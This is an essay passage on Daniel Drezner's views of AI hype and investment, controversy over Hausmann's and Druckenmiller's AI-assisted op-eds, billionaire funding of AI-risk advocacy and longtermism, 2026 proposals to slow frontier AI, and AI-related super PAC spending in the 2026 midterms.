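Drezner is skeptical of AI's promoters but does not dismiss AI. In *Three Readings About Artificial Intelligence*, published in late 2025, he recommended a column by Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times* on whether investment in AI had become a bubble. Ten loss-making AI companies were together worth nearly $1 trillion, and few of them expected to make a profit soon. He added that nearly every bubble starts with a real increase in something's value, and that the trouble comes when investors overreact. An AI crash would therefore not show that AI was worthless, just as the dot-com crash did not show that the internet was.

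For the longer term, Drezner turned to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country gains more from spreading a major new technology through its whole economy than from leading the industry that makes it. That spread can take decades. Drezner found the argument persuasive but awkward for governments, because a country could begin to lose its lead long before anyone noticed. He also endorsed Farrell's call for political scientists to study how AI could change markets, bureaucracies and democracy, even if the effects take years to appear.

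Whether AI promoters are guilty of hype depends on the claim. Their claim that AI is improving very fast has held up well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The tests measure a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled about every four months. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

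AI has progressed less evenly on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evidence supports promoters who say that AI can now do long programming jobs, but not yet those who say it can replace a research director.

Outsiders can't check everything, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take much of the case on trust, as they do with consulting firms that keep their data private.

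Whether AI will earn back what investors have put into it is a separate question. Tett's column cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the industry would need about $2 trillion in revenue by 2030 to pay for its data centers. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public in what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster offering. The offering shows that investors still believe in AI, which would also be true in a bubble. In an April column listed on Arab News' *Ricardo Hausmann & Andres Velasco* page, the economists Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco had written that "no one can be sure" and proposed asking what kind of world economy would justify the prices investors were paying.

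Claims about what AI will do for the businesses that buy it are harder to check. If Ding is right, firms may need years to reorganize their work around a new technology, so small gains at first would not prove the promoters wrong. Drezner recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Those statistics improved shortly afterward, in the 1990s. But Ding's theory also counts against promoters who promise quick results, and they could use it to excuse disappointing results for decades.

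A long delay of this kind would also weaken Andreessen's claim that slowing AI development would cause deaths. If businesses take years to benefit from AI they already have, hospitals may too, and a short pause in developing better models would then cause fewer deaths than he assumes.

### The professor and the plutocrat

By the summer of 2026, thought leaders and public intellectuals were writing with AI as well as about it. Drezner (2026) discusses the subject as academic dean of the Fletcher School in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*. He considers AI very useful for research but a tempting way to avoid the work that good writing requires. He fears that professors will stop assigning papers because they can't be sure who wrote them. He then compares two newspaper columns that criticize the Trump administration.

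Hausmann, a professor at Harvard, wrote the first, a column for the *Financial Times* that criticized the president's tariffs using his own theory of "dark matter", the hidden returns that American companies earn abroad. A few days later the newspaper added a note saying that AI had condensed a longer draft and that the newspaper's code forbids any use of AI in writing. Critics called the column "AI slop". Drezner considered the use of AI a clear ethical foul but was less sure how serious it was, given that Hausmann had worked on the theory for more than twenty years. Drezner concluded that the Ideas Industry treats a professor's use of AI as "an unpardonable sin".

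The second columnist was Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor and former mentor to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In *The Wall Street Journal* he attacked Bessent for trying to hold down long-term interest rates. In an interview the next day for NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, he said "Of course I used AI" and compared it to a calculator. He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. The *Journal* defended him and added no note for readers, according to Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*. Many people in finance were amused or impressed. Peck (2026), in *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*, quotes a former Federal Reserve economist who called it "the sickest burn of 2026" because Druckenmiller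 hadn't wasted his own time explaining why Bessent was wrong.

For Drezner, the contrast shows how uneven the Ideas Industry is. But the two men had swapped the roles he usually describes, with the professor as thought leader and the billionaire as public intellectual. The professor was applying one big idea that he had promoted for decades, while the billionaire was criticizing a policy. If status explains the different reactions, that status came from money rather than from being a thought leader or a public intellectual.

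Another explanation is that Hausmann, unlike Druckenmiller, broke his newspaper's rule. Readers may also expect different things from them, as Fortune (2026) suggests, because an investor's readers want his financial views and care less about who chose the words. Druckenmiller was criticized too, by Hensher (2026), who took his column as a bad omen in *Stanley Druckenmiller's AI use signals a bleak future for writing*. Peck also mentions a backlash against someone who is not a professor, the YouTuber Hank Green, whose viewers accused him of using AI for a script.

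Paul Gigot, who runs the *Journal*'s opinion pages, said that what mattered was whether the argument was the author's own and whether the author had "the standing and credibility to make it". Hausmann, with his Harvard chair and twenty years of work on dark matter, would probably have met that standard too, although it sounds like a rule for famous people.

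## The funding of AI-risk advocacy, 2023 to 2026

Rich technologists also pay other people to think about the future. Some of that money funds work on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Drezner discusses this funding in the first half of "The winner's intellectual curse", before he turns to Andreessen's manifesto and the group chats.

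### A claim on the future

In the forum by Atal and colleagues, Drezner begins his contribution by noting that none of the ten largest corporations of 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, whereas eight of the ten largest economies of 1980 were. States can therefore plan further ahead than firms, and Drezner treats a long time horizon as a source of power in its own right.

Drezner thinks technology billionaires believe they have escaped this limit. Jeff Bezos, Larry Page, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman have put money into "biohacking", which some people pursue to live longer and others to avoid dying at all. His argument requires only that they expect it to work. Bezos and Elon Musk also fund space companies and talk about colonizing other planets, which Drezner considers almost impossible this century.

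Drezner argues that the same outlook makes technologists willing to fund institutes that study existential risk. Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helped pay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which has since closed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Musk advises. Tallinn, Musk and Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum helped fund the Future of Life Institute in Boston. Drezner gives no amounts or dates, and his footnote cites a 2017 article in *Slate*, so readers can't tell who paid for such work after AI became a political issue.

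Drezner objects that the institutes put unlikely extinction ahead of likelier disasters. Many of them rank AI above climate change, for example, because a rogue AI might kill everyone and a hotter planet would not. The reasoning comes from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Farrell (2025) recounts its history in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Effective altruists started with measures such as mosquito nets and argued that distant strangers matter as much as neighbors. Some of their philosophers then asked why people not yet born should matter less. If humanity could have quadrillions of descendants, extinction would be far worse than any disaster that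 left survivors. Drezner adds that a longtermist could consider even the loss of 75 percent of the population small by comparison.

Drezner ends by extending his argument from research to government. People who think this way, he argues, can dismiss the harm their products do now by pointing to later benefits, and they expect money and medicine to protect them from bad weather and old age. He concludes that they want control of long-term policy because they believe nobody else looks as far ahead.

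The first steps of Drezner's argument don't fit together well. Wanting to live forever is concern for oneself, while longtermism is concern for strangers who don't exist yet. The four men he names as biohackers are also not the four he names as donors, and he links the two groups only through Musk's interest in space. A gift to a university institute doesn't give anyone control over policy. To show that donors had that control, Drezner needed evidence that their money had reached government, and *Politico* had published such evidence two years earlier.

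### Fellows in Washington

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money for the foundation, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Bordelon wrote that the network was pushing officials to put the risk of an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

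The fellowship belonged to a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to the foundation only until they could set up their own organization and pay the fellows directly. According to The New American, a right-wing magazine that summarized the report, he also denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing them. Horizon told critics that it pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for ideology. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* includes both that defense and an objection from Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Stretton called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake.

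Bordelon could have a point even if Levine and Horizon are telling the truth, because a fellowship funded by people who worry about AI will attract applicants who share that worry, even if no one asks for them. But "took over Washington" is a strong claim to make about a dozen or so fellows in a city with thousands of congressional staff. Three years later, the head of Anthropic was still asking Congress to make basic safety tests compulsory.

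The fellows don't resemble Drezner's thought leaders either, since a congressional fellow works out of public view, drafting memos that a senator may ignore. If the fellows had influence, it came from working in Congress with expertise that few others there had.

Farrell, whom Drezner cites, puts less emphasis on donors in explaining the influence of these ideas. He thinks a "monocultural community" of rationalists, longtermists and believers in superhuman AI has largely captured the debate. Its members developed their ideas from philosophy and science fiction long before anyone built the models. In his account, believers in superhuman AI founded OpenAI and persuaded rich people in Silicon Valley that they had to act. The thinkers recruited the patrons, much as Jeffrey Sachs recruited George Soros. Farrell considers most of the community sincere. He allows that founders may struggle to understand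 criticism when understanding it would jeopardize their next round of funding, but says ordinary engineers and writers face less temptation.

He also argues that AI companies have power that doesn't come from philanthropy, because they hold nearly all the data on what the best models can do. He cites research in which Google DeepMind's papers had more citations than those of the four most influential universities combined. His most important example of influence on policy is the Biden administration's refusal to sell China the most advanced chips, which he attributes mainly to officials' belief that AI would soon be able to improve itself. Some of his evidence comes from off-the-record conversations, which readers can't check.

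O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, made the crowding-out argument without mentioning donors. His best example was the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they imposed few requirements on the products the companies were already selling. He also suspected that progress from more data and computing power might stall, but METR's measurements since then show the opposite.

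Neither Farrell nor O'Shaughnessy uses Drezner's vocabulary. Drezner himself does, describing effective altruism and longtermism as ideas that technologists took from thought leaders.

### How unlikely is extinction?

The funding does not settle whether the warnings are right, since billionaires can fund true claims as well as false ones. Drezner's stronger objection is to the ranking, and it depends on his description of extinction as a low-probability risk. Many people who warn about AI would reject that description. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which Drezner cites for the ranking, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from AI and about one in a thousand from climate change. These estimates are personal judgments, but they show that Ord does not rank AI first merely by multiplying a tiny probability by the size of the future at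 stake.

An example with invented figures shows when the future matters. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, and a trillion more will live later if humanity survives. One risk is a 4 percent chance of a climate disaster that kills three quarters of the population, after which the survivors recover and the trillion still live. The other two are a 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of extinction. The table shows each probability multiplied by the number of lives lost.

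| Danger (illustrative) | Counting only people now alive | Counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| 4% chance of the climate disaster | 240 million | 240 million |
| 1% chance of extinction | 80 million | 10.08 billion |
| 10% chance of extinction | 800 million | 100.8 billion |

If the risk of extinction is 1 percent, whether it is worse than the climate disaster depends on longtermism. The climate disaster is three times as bad if only people now alive count, but the risk of extinction is 42 times as bad if future people count too. If the risk is 10 percent, it is more than three times as bad as the climate disaster even without counting future people. On that narrower count, these figures make the two equally bad when the risk is 3 percent. Drezner's criticism of longtermism therefore works against a donor who thinks the risk is 1 percent, but not against one who thinks it is 10 percent.

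A donor also has to consider how much a gift can reduce each risk. If it could cut the 10 percent risk from AI to 9.9 percent, it would be expected to save 8 million people now alive. If it could instead cut the chance of the climate disaster from 4 percent to 3.8 percent, it would be expected to save 12 million. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate can therefore still prefer to spend on climate change because the gift would save more people there, but not because AI is too unlikely to matter.

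So the disagreement is often about the odds rather than ethics. Yglesias (2024) makes a similar point in *What the AI debate is really about*. He writes that few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed, and that calling them "doomers" is like calling people who want rules for power companies "electricity doomers". He thinks most of their opponents are less optimistic about AI than they sound, because they don't expect superintelligence to arrive.

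AI-risk advocates don't fit neatly into Drezner's types. Their warnings of extinction make them sound more like his pessimistic public intellectuals than his optimistic thought leaders. But many are hedgehogs with one big idea, as his thought leaders are, and some are also optimistic about what AI could bring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Farrell describes as an AI guru, expects either extinction or a future in which robot servants for everyone would count as a modest ambition. A patron who wants a big, hopeful project can find one in trying to prevent extinction and reach that future.

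### Who gains from a slowdown?

By 2026 many of the people asking for limits worked for AI companies. In July, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wanted the option of slowing down, and said that no company or country could easily do so alone while its competitors kept going.

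Dario Amodei went further in September 2026, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside the labs and speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

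The main public case for slowing AI down in 2026 didn't depend on longtermism, whatever its role in starting the field. The employees' statement is about losing control of systems that its signers expect soon, and it doesn't mention distant generations. Amodei writes about cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and his personal reason for wanting AI is that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

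David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, saw a commercial motive. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September he suggested someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic that helped set off the new push for reform. In November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford but start-ups can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". In an invented example, a $5 million audit would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but all the revenue of a start-up with $5 million in sales.

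The argument is serious, and Sacks's political opponents have made it too. The AI researcher Deborah Raji told *Politico* in 2023 that a licensing system would entrench the leading companies, and O'Shaughnessy feared that licenses would hurt small firms and open-source developers. How strong the argument is depends on which models a law covers. A law limited to the few most powerful models would not affect the "small custom models" that Sacks wants to protect. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. Stricter rules for those models would cost start-ups more.

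The donors' investments can support either reading. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Strict rules could protect that investment from new competitors, as Raji feared. They could also reduce its value, since a company that must wait before using or selling its best model earns less from it. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may be used to help build the next one. The leading company would lose some of the benefit of having the best model, but its rivals would have to wait too, which would make its lead safer.

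Anthropic's actions in 2026 are just as hard to interpret. It delayed training its next model by six weeks, which costs money, but kept to its plan to sell shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and had told investors it saw a potential market of $30 trillion. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected that no industry can be trusted to restrain itself, a point he made more bluntly in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank regulators, but bank regulators can punish a bank. Karpf's criticism is better than Sacks's because it doesn't depend on guessing Amodei's motives, and by November Amodei had partly accepted it by asking for legal force.

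### Rich funders on both sides

In the 2026 midterm elections both camps spent heavily through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts their spending on AI at $72.3 million by November 6. Groups that wanted stricter rules outspent pro-industry groups, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

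The main industry network, Leading the Future, had received $25 million each from Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. On the other side, Anthropic had given $40 million to the nonprofit Public First Action; Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* had earlier reported $20 million. A third group of funders included teachers' unions and Democratic donors, whose committees wanted to make AI money politically toxic.

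Brockman's case shows how little a donation may reveal about the donor's views. Weeks after the election, he and Altman published a memo in favor of shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Leading the Future, the network he donated to, holds that regulation entrenches big companies and helps China, so nobody could have predicted the memo from his donation. The two positions are compatible if Brockman wants one national law and no state laws, which the network also favors.

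The industry-funded Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered in the general election. Gage counts three such races, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts one. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Public First's own record gives reason to doubt this. It backed candidates in both parties with money from the same donors, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so party probably mattered much more than either side's spending. Hashim, who thinks safety groups did well, also says AI did not decide most people's votes.

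The money may matter more between elections. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. White adds that these groups win an impressive share of their races by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's committees less after November. The effect of this fear resembles the self-censorship Drezner expects of thinkers who depend on patrons, except that a politician may keep quiet to avoid an attack rather than to keep a grant.

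Patrons on both sides can also make an opinion look more popular than it is. Transformer found that Build American AI, a pro-industry group that lists more than 500,000 supporters, had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar per supporter. It also reported in March that Anthropic employees planned to give away billions, much of which could go to nonprofits close to effective altruism. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, but these donors' wealth is in an AI company, so the amount they can give will depend on its share price.

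Both sides have rich funders, so patronage can't explain why one person believes AI is dangerous and another doesn't. It does help explain which disagreements get campaigns, fellowships and advertisements. Gage lists six factions in AI politics, and the one concerned with AI ethics has influence but spent nothing on the election. Eric Alterman worried about this kind of gap in his review of Drezner's book. Yet voters in ten states opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, even though the industry's richest companies had strong reason to want the opposite result.
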